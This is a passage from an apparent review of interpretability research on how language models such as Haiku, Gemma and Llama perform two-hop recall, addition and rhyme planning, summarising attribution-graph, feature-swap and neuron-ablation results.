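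They condense the measurements into a short list of numbers called a cross-prompt activation signature. It records, among other things, how consistently the feature peaks on the same word, how many different words it peaks on, and how widely its activity spreads through the prompt. It also compares function words, such as "is" and "the", with words that carry content:

$$d = 100 \cdot \frac{\max_{\text{func}} - \max_{\text{sem}}}{\max_{\text{overall}}}$$

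Here $\max_{\text{func}}$ and $\max_{\text{sem}}$ are the feature's highest activations on function words and content words, and $\max_{\text{overall}}$ is its highest activation anywhere. If a feature peaks at 60 on "is" and at 15 on content words, $d$ is 75. Rules applied in a fixed order then give each feature one of four roles, or set it aside if no role fits.

| Role | Pattern across the probes | Example |
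|---|---|---|
| Semantic-dictionary | Peaks on the same content word each time | A feature for "iPhone" |
| Semantic-concept | Peaks on several related content words | A feature for "Edward", "Hopper" and his painting "Nighthawks" |
| Relationship | Is active across much of the prompt, with no clear peak | A feature active throughout prompts about Delaware and its capital |
| Say-X | Peaks on function words near a particular content word | A feature that peaks on "by" or "is" and promotes the founder of a company |

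A say-X feature must have a $d$ of at least 50, almost always peak on function words, and come from layer 7 or later. The program names the feature after the content word that the feature seems to promote, searching up to seven words away. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

The roles describe what a feature does within a prompt, and features with the same role can be generic or bespoke. A dictionary feature for "capital" helps with every question about state capitals, while one for "Dallas" helps only with questions about that city. "Say (capital)" and "Say (Austin)" differ in the same way. To tell generic features from bespoke ones, a researcher still has to compare graphs for different questions.

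On the Dallas prompt, Gemma's graph had 1,182 features after pruning. The program placed 458 of them in eight supernodes: capital, state, Texas, Dallas, Austin, Say (capital), Say (Texas) and Say (Austin). It left the other 724 ungrouped. A public human annotation of the same graph groups 21 features into five supernodes. The automatic groups carry 53% of the influence from the input words to the output, compared with 30% for the human ones, which is a modest gain for more than twenty times as many features.

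The two groupings did about equally well in a causal test. For each of the other 49 states, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the state's features and amplified features from the Dallas graph to see whether Gemma would answer "Austin". It did for 40 states with the automatic groups and 38 with the human ones, but for none when they shuffled the human labels. The human version amplified only four features at a time on average, compared with about 97 for the automatic version. A few well-chosen features are evidently enough to redirect the answer for most states, so a long list of features about Texas does not mean that the model needs all of them.

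### Swap rates in four domains

Birardi and Paulo then ran swaps between all pairs of states and in three other kinds of two-hop recall: who wrote the book a character appears in, who founded the company that makes a product, and the first name of a painting's artist. Each question has an input, an intermediate and an answer, which for states are the city, the state and the capital. Every swap suppresses the features of one example and amplifies those of another, and it succeeds if the new answer appears in the model's short continuation. The attention patterns were free to change, unlike in the Haiku experiments, so a success is less likely to follow just from how the graph was built.

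For each pair, the researchers tried all seven combinations of the input, intermediate and answer features. When a swap failed, they also searched for a better amplification strength, and they counted the best result. The table gives success rates for this procedure and for the single combination that worked best when used on every pair. The random control changed the same number of features from the same layers. The influence-matched control added features from each graph, most influential first, until their total influence equalled that of the labelled features.

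| Domain | Pairs | Best result for each pair | One combination for all pairs | Random features | Influence-matched features |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 43.6% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 66.7% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 34.1% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The headline figure of 72.8% for states depends a good deal on picking the best result. Using state and capital features for every pair gave a rate of 43.6%. Choosing the best combination for each pair raised it to 69.8%, and searching for a better strength added the last three points. The random control also counted the best of several attempts, but the influence-matched control had no choice of combinations. Even so, 43.6% is about ten times the rate of the influence-matched control, so the state labels clearly identify features that matter.

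An earlier version of the Dallas test shows how much the choice of combination can help. In that version, sets of the 21, 100 or 200 most influential features were given the automatic labels and could be used in the same seven combinations. They redirected 63%, 69% and 82% of the states to Austin, compared with 6%, 12% and 2% without this help. Birardi and Paulo reject the earlier version because the control was supposed to work without the labels. That is reasonable, but the results also suggest that knowing whether a feature belongs to the city, the state or the capital matters more than having an especially good set of features.

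Swaps that include answer features are a weak test of two-step recall, because amplifying "Say (Austin)" can produce "Austin" without the model recalling the capital. Changing only the intermediate features is a better test, because the model still has to derive the answer from them. At the standard strength, this worked for 63.3% of book pairs and 24.1% of state pairs, but only 9.1% of product pairs and 1.1% of painting pairs. The book result is good evidence that Gemma uses the book as an intermediate step in recalling the author, but there is almost no such evidence for paintings.

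Adding the input features usually lowered the success rate. For states, including the city as well as the state and capital lowered it from 43.6% to 31.5%. For books, including the character lowered it from 66.7% to 5.6%. Birardi and Paulo argue that this happens because input features represent what the model reads, while the others represent what it should produce. City features are thus part of the graph and bespoke to each question, but intervening on them is not a good way to change the answer.

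Some failures reveal mislabeled features. In a swap from Vermont to Kansas, the model named Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of Topeka. The "Kansas" features seem to have represented cities in Kansas more than the state as something with a capital. In a swap from Windows to Oculus, the model produced "Rift", an Oculus product, instead of the founder, Palmer Luckey. Other failures probably occur because the model has learned only weakly the fact that the shared parts of the graph need to retrieve. Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska were hard to use as targets, and Gemma often fails to name their capitals even without intervention.

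Paintings were also difficult for other reasons. First names such as "Claude" and "Pablo" have many associations outside art, and 17% of the nodes in these graphs were error nodes. The influence-matched control covered only 56 of the 90 pairs. On those pairs, the figures were 7.1% for the control and 16.1% for the labelled features, and the difference was not statistically significant. All four domains also use a single model and English prompts, so they provide little evidence of how widely the roles apply.

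### Shortcuts beside the two-step path

Shortcuts also appear in Gemma. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues describe a graph for "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" in which Texas features come before "say Austin" features, while other paths go directly from Dallas to Austin. The Llama result is compatible with such shortcuts, since "Austin" stayed the top answer without the joint Dallas and Texas cluster. But that cluster may also have missed some neurons that represent Texas.

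It is hard to say how much of the answer comes from each route. In the California swap, Haiku said "Sacramento" even though the Dallas features, and so the shortcut to Austin, were still active. The shortcut was therefore weaker than the injected state features, but the researchers chose the strength of those features, so the result doesn't measure the relative strength of the two routes in the undisturbed model.

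The balance matters when editing what a model knows. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes knowledge edits that failed because "shortcut neurons" linked the start of a question directly to its answer. For example, if a model were edited to treat Houston as the capital of Texas, a direct link from Dallas to Austin could still produce the old answer. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* also reports widespread shortcut-like memorisation in modern language models. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions the common assumption that a model resolves the hops one after another in successive layers, so the orderly sequence in the Dallas graph may not be typical of multi-hop recall.

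Shortcuts are also easy to miss when counting features. The link from Dallas to Austin joins two groups that the graph would contain anyway, so removing it would not change the number of generic or bespoke features. But the mechanism would become more reusable, because the answer would then depend entirely on a step that works for every city in Texas.

### What Dallas and Oakland have in common

Birardi and Paulo compared the features in the Gemma graphs for Dallas and Oakland. They found 119 features that appeared in both graphs and belonged to the same supernode in each. These mostly handle the structure of the question, such as function words and the request for a capital. Another 55 features appeared only in the Dallas graph and 62 only in the Oakland graph.

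The remaining 29 features appeared in both graphs but under different names. Fifteen went from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)", four from "Texas" to "California", three from "Dallas" to "Oakland", two from "Say (Texas)" to "Say (California)", and one from "Austin" to "Sacramento". The other four changes made no obvious sense. A feature labelled "Say (Austin)" on one prompt and "Say (Sacramento)" on the other can't be what makes the model choose between them. It more likely promotes place names or capitals in general, and its label reflects the particular prompt. Not all the features in the "say Austin" group are therefore bespoke.

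This pair is unusually favourable, with an overlap at about the 93rd percentile among pairs of states. Birardi and Paulo report averages 10 to 15 percentage points lower. Still, the pair and the swaps together give a fairly consistent picture of what a model can reuse when the question changes from one state to another. It can reuse the features that recognise a request for a capital, those that promote the names of capitals, and some that respond to whichever state or city is under discussion. It has to replace the features that identify the particular city and state, and those that distinguish "Austin" from "Sacramento". It also needs a different stored link for each fact, from Oakland to California and from California to Sacramento. The swaps show that the new links work with the old "say a capital" features, but they don't show that the model could do without a separate link for every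 state.

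## Addition: lookup features used in many contexts

In the Dallas graph, the step from Texas to Austin looks like a stored fact that Haiku combines with more general parts. Haiku also uses stored results to add 36 + 59. It doesn't seem to add the digits column by column and carry, although that short procedure works for every sum. Instead, it works out the last digit of the answer and its approximate size in parallel, and both calculations depend on lookup features. A lookup feature is active for one combination of inputs and promotes the result stored for that combination.

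### The graph for 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which it completes with 95. (They included the prefix because the 18-layer model adds much better with it.) To find out what each feature does in addition, they ran all 10,000 such prompts with numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded how active the feature was on the "=" sign. They show the results in an operand plot, a square grid with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. A feature that responds to one particular sum appears as a diagonal line, because 1 + 94, 2 + 93 and so on lie on the same diagonal. A feature that depends on the last digits of both numbers appears as regularly spaced points. The plot shows the feature's activity on every problem in this set, so researchers are less likely to mislabel it than if they had only a handful of text samples.

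On the tokens for 36 and 59, separate features represent the whole number, its last digit and its approximate size. The last-digit path runs from the final 9 to a feature for adding a number that ends in 9, and then to "_6 + _9", the digit-pair lookup feature described above, where the underscores stand for any earlier digits. This lookup feature promotes a feature for sums that end in 5. On the magnitude path, a feature for adding a number near 57 promotes a lookup feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which promotes a feature for sums near 92. A third path has moderate precision.

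The model needs both the last digit and the approximate magnitude to get 95. Only one number in any ten consecutive numbers ends in 5, so a rough estimate of the size is enough once the model has the last digit. The paths meet in a feature for sums ending in 95. This feature and those before it promote the output "95". Almost no features represent the complete answer until the last few layers. For other sums, the prompt-independent weights also connect operand features to lookup features, and lookup features to sum features.

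If we take the labels on the last-digit path literally and assume that the order of the two numbers doesn't matter, we can work out how many of the 10,000 sums each feature should help with.

| Feature | Active when | Share of the 10,000 sums |
|---|---|---:|
| add _9 | At least one number ends in 9 | 19% |
| _6 + _9 | One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 | 2% |
| sum ends in 5 | The answer ends in 5 | 10% |
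| sum ends in 95 | The answer is 95 or 195 | 1% |

The lookup feature has much narrower coverage than the features on either side of it, because the "sum ends in 5" feature can take input from lookup features for five different pairs of digits (0 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 6 and 9, 7 and 8). A complete table of last digits has 55 pairs. If the model had one lookup feature for each, this part of addition would consist of 55 bespoke features that feed into ten broader ones.

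### Suppressing one path at a time

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by flipping the sign of one group of features at a time. Flipping the features for the final 6 of 36 weakened the whole last-digit path, including the "_6 + _9" and "sum ends in 95" features, but left the magnitude path mostly intact. Haiku then confidently answered 98. Flipping the features for the final 9 instead gave 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself doesn't explain both answers, since it would give 98 in the first case but 92 in the second. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into these digits. The more reliable finding is that the answer stayed in the nineties both times.

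Flipping the features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers weakened the magnitude path but left the last-digit path unchanged. Flipping the "_6 + _9" feature spread Haiku's answers over a range of about 5, which suggests that the remaining paths still gave the size of the sum fairly precisely. Flipping the "sum ends in 95" feature spread them over a wider range.

All these results concern a single sum, and flipping a feature is a stronger change than removing it. The results are therefore better evidence that the two paths are separate than evidence of how much each contributes.

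### The parallelogram constraint

A feature for sums ending in 5 would be more useful than one for a 6 and a 9, so why does the model need the narrower feature at all? Ameisen and colleagues' answer is that a feature cannot detect a sum directly from the two numbers. Suppose that attention copies information about the numbers $a$ and $b$ to the "=" sign, where it simply adds up. The input to a feature there is then

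$$h(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the contributions of the two numbers and $c$ is a constant. Now take four small sums. Two of them equal 5, and the other two combine the same numbers differently:

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = u(1) + u(2) + v(3) + v(4) + 2c = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its inputs for those two sums both exceed its threshold. Its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same total, so at least one of them must exceed the threshold too. The feature is then also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which equal 4 and 6, so no feature with this kind of input can respond to every sum of 5 and nothing else. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint because the four combined inputs form the corners of a parallelogram.

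The constraint allows a feature for sums of at least 5, because larger numbers can contribute more. But it rules out a feature for sums near 92. Such a feature would be active for 40 + 52 and 52 + 40, so it would also be active for 40 + 40 or 52 + 52, whose sums are well outside the range. This is why the magnitude path also needs lookup features.

The constraint applies only to a single step, because once a layer of features has applied its thresholds, later features can combine the results in ways the original inputs did not allow. The "_6 + _9" feature probably relies on this. It responds to the two digits in either order, so with purely additive input it would also have to be active for 6 + 6 or 9 + 9. But in the graph it receives input from features such as "add something that ends in 9", which have already applied a threshold.

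### Whether gated models escape it

According to Ameisen and colleagues, the constraint holds for Haiku's neurons as well as for the dictionary's features, because both apply a nonlinear function to a sum of inputs. Many open models, including the Llama 3 family, instead use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two sums. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, write the activation of a gated neuron as

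$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i$$

where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are two different weighted sums of the same residual stream, and $\sigma$ is a smooth function whose output has the same sign as its input.

Multiplication removes the constraint. As an invented example, suppose a single neuron multiplies $g = a + b - 4$ by $u = 6 - a - b$. When $a$ and $b$ add up to 5, both factors are 1 and the neuron's activation is positive. When they add up to 4 or 6, one factor is zero, so the activation is zero. For any other whole-number sum, the factors have opposite signs and the activation is negative. The neuron is therefore positive only when the sum is 5, although other neurons would have to cancel its large negative values.

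The parallelogram constraint therefore doesn't apply to gated models in principle, but it still applies to a transcoder trained on one, because each transcoder feature thresholds a single sum. So lookup features found in a gated model could be partly a product of the transcoder. The extent depends on how the model uses its gates. Shabalin and Piotrowski show that a gated neuron at high activation is selective for roughly one direction in the residual stream, which would make it behave more like an ordinary neuron.

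### The same features outside arithmetic

The "_6 + _9" feature is also active in text that isn't about arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements that Lindsey and colleagues examined, each observation lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was most active where a 39-minute observation had started at minute 6 and the model had to predict its end, at minute 45. In another table, a company's costs rose by about 9,000 dollars a row. The feature was active after a cost of 26,880 dollars, where the next figure begins with 35.

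Neither table contains a plus sign, so the model has to infer from the layout that it should add. These two cases show only that the feature was active. There is stronger evidence that the model used addition features to predict the year in a citation to the journal *Polymer*. The citation gives volume 36 and the year 1995. The journal was founded in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year. In the graph for this prediction, Lindsey and colleagues recognised five features from plain addition problems. These combined with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

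Suppressing the "_6 + _9" feature had only a weak direct effect on the predicted year, but it changed the prediction indirectly through the sum and output features. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "_9 + _9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The new last digit matched the substituted digit pair, much as swapping Texas for California gave Sacramento in the Dallas graph. The rest of the citation circuit could evidently use whichever result the lookup step supplied.

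In the citation example, therefore, generic features do the addition and bespoke features supply the numbers. Lindsey and colleagues leave open what triggers addition in Haiku across such varied text, and what determines which numbers it adds. If each kind of text needs its own features for this, much of a typical graph could be bespoke even though the addition features are shared.

The result of a lookup can also be an intermediate step. In the earlier example "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", features that represent the type of expression help the model treat 9 as a number to multiply rather than as its answer. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign of a general strategy, in which the same lookup features take part in different circuits and features for the context determine which circuit prevails. One graph can only suggest such a strategy, and they describe no interventions on this example.

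Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku in a chat to add 36 and 59, and then to explain how it got the answer. Haiku described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for its answer contained the same operand, lookup and sum features as the graph for the bare sum, and these did not match the method Haiku described. The researchers suggest that models learn to explain addition by imitating explanations in their training text, separately from how they learn to add.

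### A bag of heuristics

The idea of parallel, approximate rules predates these graphs. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied the MLP neurons of four models, mainly Llama3-8B, and introduced the kind of plot that Ameisen and colleagues later used for features. It concluded that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each make certain answers slightly more likely. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron promotes all answers between 150 and 180, while others respond to properties such as the first number being even. The right answer is the most likely output because it satisfies more of the active rules than other answers do.

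About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) in the middle and late layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to at least one of their heuristics. That figure depends on their choice of categories and on a fairly lenient rule, which required a 60% overlap between the prompts that activated a neuron and those that fitted the heuristic. The removal test, which switched off all neurons of one heuristic type, gives more direct support. It lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems that fitted the heuristic, and by less on other problems. The model kept much of its accuracy because each problem fits several heuristics.

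On this account, addition uses many small rules, some more bespoke than others. A rule for even first numbers applies to half of all sums, while a rule for adding a number to itself applies to only 1% of the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Arithmetic operations also share only some of these rules. About 45% of the neurons important for addition, subtraction, multiplication or division mattered for that operation alone.

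Nikankin and colleagues also asked why the method sometimes fails. Problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had slightly more matching heuristics than those it got right, but together these heuristics boosted the correct answer somewhat less. Errors therefore seem less likely to come from a missing component, such as a lookup feature for one pair of digits, than from components that are present but respond too weakly.

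### The clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a mechanism that covers every sum in the same way. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, and found that all three represent a number $a$ by its size and by its position on several circles. The representation is a linear function of

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]$$

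with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a helix. On the circle with period 10, numbers with the same last digit share a position, like the hours on a clock with ten marks. A number ending in 6 sits at 216 degrees and one ending in 9 at 324 degrees. Together they make 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position for 5. A single rule for adding angles thus replaces all 55 entries in the table of last digits.

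They found that in GPT-J, attention heads in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position, the MLP blocks of layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. They tested the fit with activation patching, which copies internal activity from one prompt into another and measures the effect on the output. At some layers, a helix for the sum with nine parameters preserved more of the model's performance than a standard 27-dimensional summary of the same activity.

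The step that matters most for the clock is also the least understood. To add two angles, a model could use the identity

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this calculation in GPT-J. The identity requires products of a term for one number and a term for the other, and the parallelogram constraint shows why an ordinary neuron can't produce these in one step. GPT-J's MLPs are not gated, so it would have to approximate the products with many neurons. Each of those could look like a heuristic by itself. The sum for Llama3.1-8B also fitted a helix less well than it did in the other models, which Kantamneni and Tegmark put down to gating. They accept that the clock may be one of several methods working together.

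The two accounts are largely compatible. Ameisen and colleagues see the last-digit and magnitude paths in Haiku as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the clock. But some important features in their graphs, such as one for sums that begin with 9, have no simple description in terms of circles. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier work into algorithmic and heuristic explanations, and offers a layer-by-layer account of multi-digit addition in LLaMA-3-8B to connect them. It counts a study of Fourier-like features, which resemble the clock's circles, as evidence for heuristics, so the division isn't sharp.

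### One adder for numbers, months and code

The most direct evidence for a shared mechanism comes from questions that don't look like sums. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents months in a circle of twelve and could have moved six places round the circle.

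To show this, Feucht and colleagues found the small part of the residual stream that carries the result at layer 18 and copied it between prompts. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made Llama answer "February". Copying from a question about months into a sum made it answer with the total before conversion, such as 14 or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases, and never with a month. When the copied result came from a question Llama had answered wrongly, it still gave the correct total in 63% of cases. Many of Llama's mistakes therefore came from the bespoke step of turning a total into a month, rather than from the shared step of adding.

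Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP at that layer, do most of the addition. Switching them off lowered accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP lowered it only to 86%. Using the same selection rule, Feucht and colleagues found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, all but one of which were among the 28. The neurons form groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Within each group, their outputs sum to a vector that points to the correct position on the circle for that period.

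This partly reconciles the two accounts. Each of these neurons is a heuristic of the kind that Nikankin and colleagues described, responding to a pattern such as an even number plus an odd one, and together they carry out the clock's calculation. Switching off the two neurons with period 2 made neighbouring answers with the wrong parity more likely, so each group of neurons refines a result that the others already give approximately. However, the detailed evidence covers only one layer of one model, and it may miss neurons with longer periods, since most of the remaining errors involved two large numbers.

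In the calendar and clock-time questions, about 17 of the 28 Llama neurons take one number through the gate and the other through the second factor. For example, one neuron's gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its second factor responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. This resembles an entry in a lookup table, which an ordinary neuron could also represent. For plain sums, both factors of every neuron respond to both numbers. It is therefore still unclear how much Llama relies on the extra freedom that multiplication gives it.

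Shabalin and Piotrowski checked how well transcoders recover these 28 neurons. In the largest public dictionary they tested for this layer, 87 features write to the same part of the residual stream. Of these, 63 closely match individual neurons in what they write, and their operand plots have an average correlation of 0.78 with those of the neurons. Removing all 87 lowered accuracy from about 94% to 31%, almost as far as removing the neurons did. The dictionary therefore captures most of the mechanism but divides it among three times as many units.

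The other 24 features are harder to interpret. Removing them alone had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of incomplete training. But removing only the 63 well-matched features lowered accuracy to just 75%, a much smaller drop than removing all 87 did. The 24 may therefore partly compensate when the other 63 are removed.

Models also reuse some neurons across different ways of writing the same problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared bare sums, Python code and word problems in three Llama-3 models. They ranked the neurons in each layer separately for each format and selected those that ranked highly in all three. Llama-3-8B kept nearly all of its addition performance when they left these shared neurons intact and replaced the activity of the other late-layer MLP neurons with average values.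 Removing the shared neurons hurt performance far more than removing an equal number at random.

Naganna and colleagues then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run to the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of a different one. The result doesn't quite establish that, because the copied activity comes from layers in which the model has already worked out the answer. The copying may only have supplied that answer to layers that can use it in any format.

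The shared neurons' functions only partly match across formats. For addition, 53.9% of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same heuristic families in all three formats, compared with between 20% and 25% for the other operations. But a neuron can belong to several families, and for addition the average overlap between the families assigned in any two formats was 0.83. Most of these neurons probably keep their main role when the format changes, even if some of their other responses change.

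## Rhyming and diagnosis: narrow concepts as intermediate steps

Haiku's answer to the Dallas question depends on Texas, which the prompt never mentions. Rhyming and medical diagnosis are similar cases. When Haiku writes a line of verse that ends in "rabbit", features for that word are active before the line begins. When it suggests a question to ask a patient, features for a disease that the prompt doesn't name connect the patient's symptoms to that question. The intermediate concept is narrow in both cases, but Haiku could use some of the steps around it for many other prompts.

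### The rabbit couplet

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they traced the graph back from "rabbit", they found an important group of features on the newline token, the line break after the first line. They had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line with no particular ending in mind and then picking a word that both rhymed and made sense.

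The path starts from the word "it" at the end of the first line. Features there activate features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et", and these activate features for whole words that could complete the rhyme, including "rabbit" and "habit". The word features then promote "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line, just before the model outputs "rabbit". The full graph also has features for words that contain an "ab" sound, so Haiku seems to have matched more of "grab it" than its last syllable.

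To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. They did this at one token position at a time, and it affected the prediction of the final word only at the newline.

The graph for the word "like", in the middle of the line, also contained the "rabbit" features. They promoted a group of comparison features that are active before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Haiku switch to wording that suited the other candidate, and it wrote of "a powerful habit". The planned word thus influences the words that lead up to it as well as the end of the line.

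As a broader test, Lindsey and colleagues injected the "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, even where the word didn't rhyme. After a first line ending in "light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Three of the four sample lines published for "rabbit" contain a comparison with "like a", but none of the four for "green" do. These are a few selected successes, but they fit the idea that the link from "rabbit" to comparisons also works in other poems. One of the three comparisons ends in "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

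The injections show that Haiku can build a line around such a feature, but not how often it does so without intervention. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the dictionary lacked features for the other planned words, or Haiku doesn't always plan.

### Sounds, phrases and words

In a prompt family made up of many couplets on varied subjects, the comparison features could help with any line that compares one thing to another. They could also help with a good deal of prose. A feature for rhymes with "it" could help with every couplet whose first line ends in that sound. It is less generic than the comparison features but much more generic than "rabbit", which would matter in only a handful of couplets. A rhyme-sound feature is shared by many specific cases, like the "sum ends in 5" feature in addition.

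The word features are bespoke within this family, but they aren't specific to poetry. The "green" feature is active on the word "green" in many kinds of text, even when misspelled. If the "rabbit" feature works the same way, Haiku writes the couplet using a feature that it also uses for text about pets or farming. Unusually, a rhyme activates the feature here, at a line break several words before Haiku writes "rabbit", and a count of features would not show this.

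### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Many nouns can follow "like a", so the rabbit couplet is a fairly weak test of whether a planned word shapes the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen used cases where the planned word determines the one before it. They gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for "an accountant". The models have to output "an" before the noun, so choosing it correctly suggests that the noun has already had some influence.

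Their definition of planning has two conditions. In forward planning, a model's internal representation of a word or concept causes it to output that word or concept later than the next token. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to produce a context that suits the word. For example, in the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might represent Austin as soon as it has read "Texas", and might fail to output "Austin" if researchers removed that representation. This would be forward planning. For it to be backward planning as well, the representation would have to help produce "is", which is unlikely because "is" is easy to predict without knowing the capital.

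The test had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 required "a" and 105 required "an". All the models did well on "a", but the two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose it. Of the five models whose graphs the researchers traced, only the largest, with 14 billion, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. In its graph for the accountant prompt, features for "accountant" lead to features that promote the article "an".

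Hanna and Ameisen observe that these planning features seem simply to represent the planned word and are not specific to planning. The same was true of "green" in Haiku. An "accountant" feature can therefore contribute to a plan on one prompt and just represent the subject of the text on another, so a researcher can't identify a planning feature from its label alone.

The researchers also found that only a small share of the prompt's influence on the output passed through the planned-word features, even when the model correctly chose "an". They think much of the rest probably passes through features that recognise the need for an article and promote both "a" and "an", much as "say a capital" promotes every capital.

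Features that promote both articles do little to decide between them, so a small share of the influence can still determine the answer. Removing the planned-word features lowered the probability of the correct article, but only in cases that needed "an". Multiplying their activity by five in cases the model had got wrong greatly raised the probability of "an", even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying the activity of randomly chosen features did not have this effect. The bespoke features seem to matter most where the usual choice, "a", would be wrong.

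The "accountant" features raise the score of "an" largely through later features, such as those for saying "a" or "an", rather than directly. When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, the effects were much weaker. When they boosted planned-word features in the middle of children's stories, the models often produced the word but seldom put an article in front of it. Evidently, a bespoke feature for a noun can't lead the model to write the right words before it without help from the context.

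A second task shows that a model can compute an answer without using it to choose the words that come before it. Models had to continue a sentence such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1". Small models could do the subtraction but chose the wrong verb, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". They may have computed the number before choosing the verb, or only afterwards, in time to output it.

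Attribution graphs can miss the narrower parts of a plan, as a small experiment in Chinese shows. Chinese requires a particular measure word between a number and a noun. Across ten prompts, the researchers found features for the upcoming noun, such as "bird" or "painting". Features that promote measure words in general were also common, but features for the specific measure word were often absent. Replacing one prompt's noun features with another's changed the measure word as expected in up to 52% of cases, and about half as often when the researchers blocked indirect effects. Some of the influence must therefore pass through later parts of the model, probably including features for specific measure words that the transcoders failed to capture. If so, counting features on these prompts would make the mechanism look more generic than it is.

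The graphs for these tasks often share a layout, in which features for a planned word activate later features that promote a suitable preceding word. But Hanna and Ameisen found no single planning mechanism behind them. They suggest that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with common and simple cases.

### Rhyming without an early choice of word

Hanna and Ameisen also had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets on 43 topics. The largest traced model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time and matched at least the vowel about 80% of the time. In the larger models, rhyming depended mainly on generic parts. Late in the second line, "near end of line" features activate and direct attention to the end of the first line, which "end of line" features mark. Attention then carries the rhyme features from there into the second line, where they promote a rhyming word. After the model produces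 that word, "end of line" features cause it to finish the line.

The line-position features can be used in any couplet. The rhyme features can also be reused quite widely, because the models represent the vowel and the final consonant separately. The rhyme in "stayed", for example, combines a feature for the vowel with one for the "d", and either could contribute to other rhymes. The attribution graph holds attention fixed, so the researchers tested the role of the line-position features with interventions. On couplets that had originally rhymed, suppressing either kind of feature cut rhyming accuracy to below 20% in all but the smallest model. Boosting the "near end of line" features at the start of the second line made the larger models rhyme more than two tokens early.

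In the larger models, replacing the rhyme features at the end of the first line with features for another sound changed the rhyme as intended in about 40% of cases. This is forward planning, since the features acted several tokens before the rhyme. There was little sign of backward planning, as the wording a model produced under the intervention evidently did little to prepare for the new rhyme. With the new rhyme features still in place, the model was about as likely to reach that rhyme after its original wording as after the new wording.

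In a few couplets, the largest model's graphs contained features for a specific coming word, such as "night" before the model wrote "in the night". The model may use these features to plan a short phrase, but when the researchers boosted such features in stories, the 14-billion-parameter model coherently adapted the preceding words to the coming word in only about 10% of cases.

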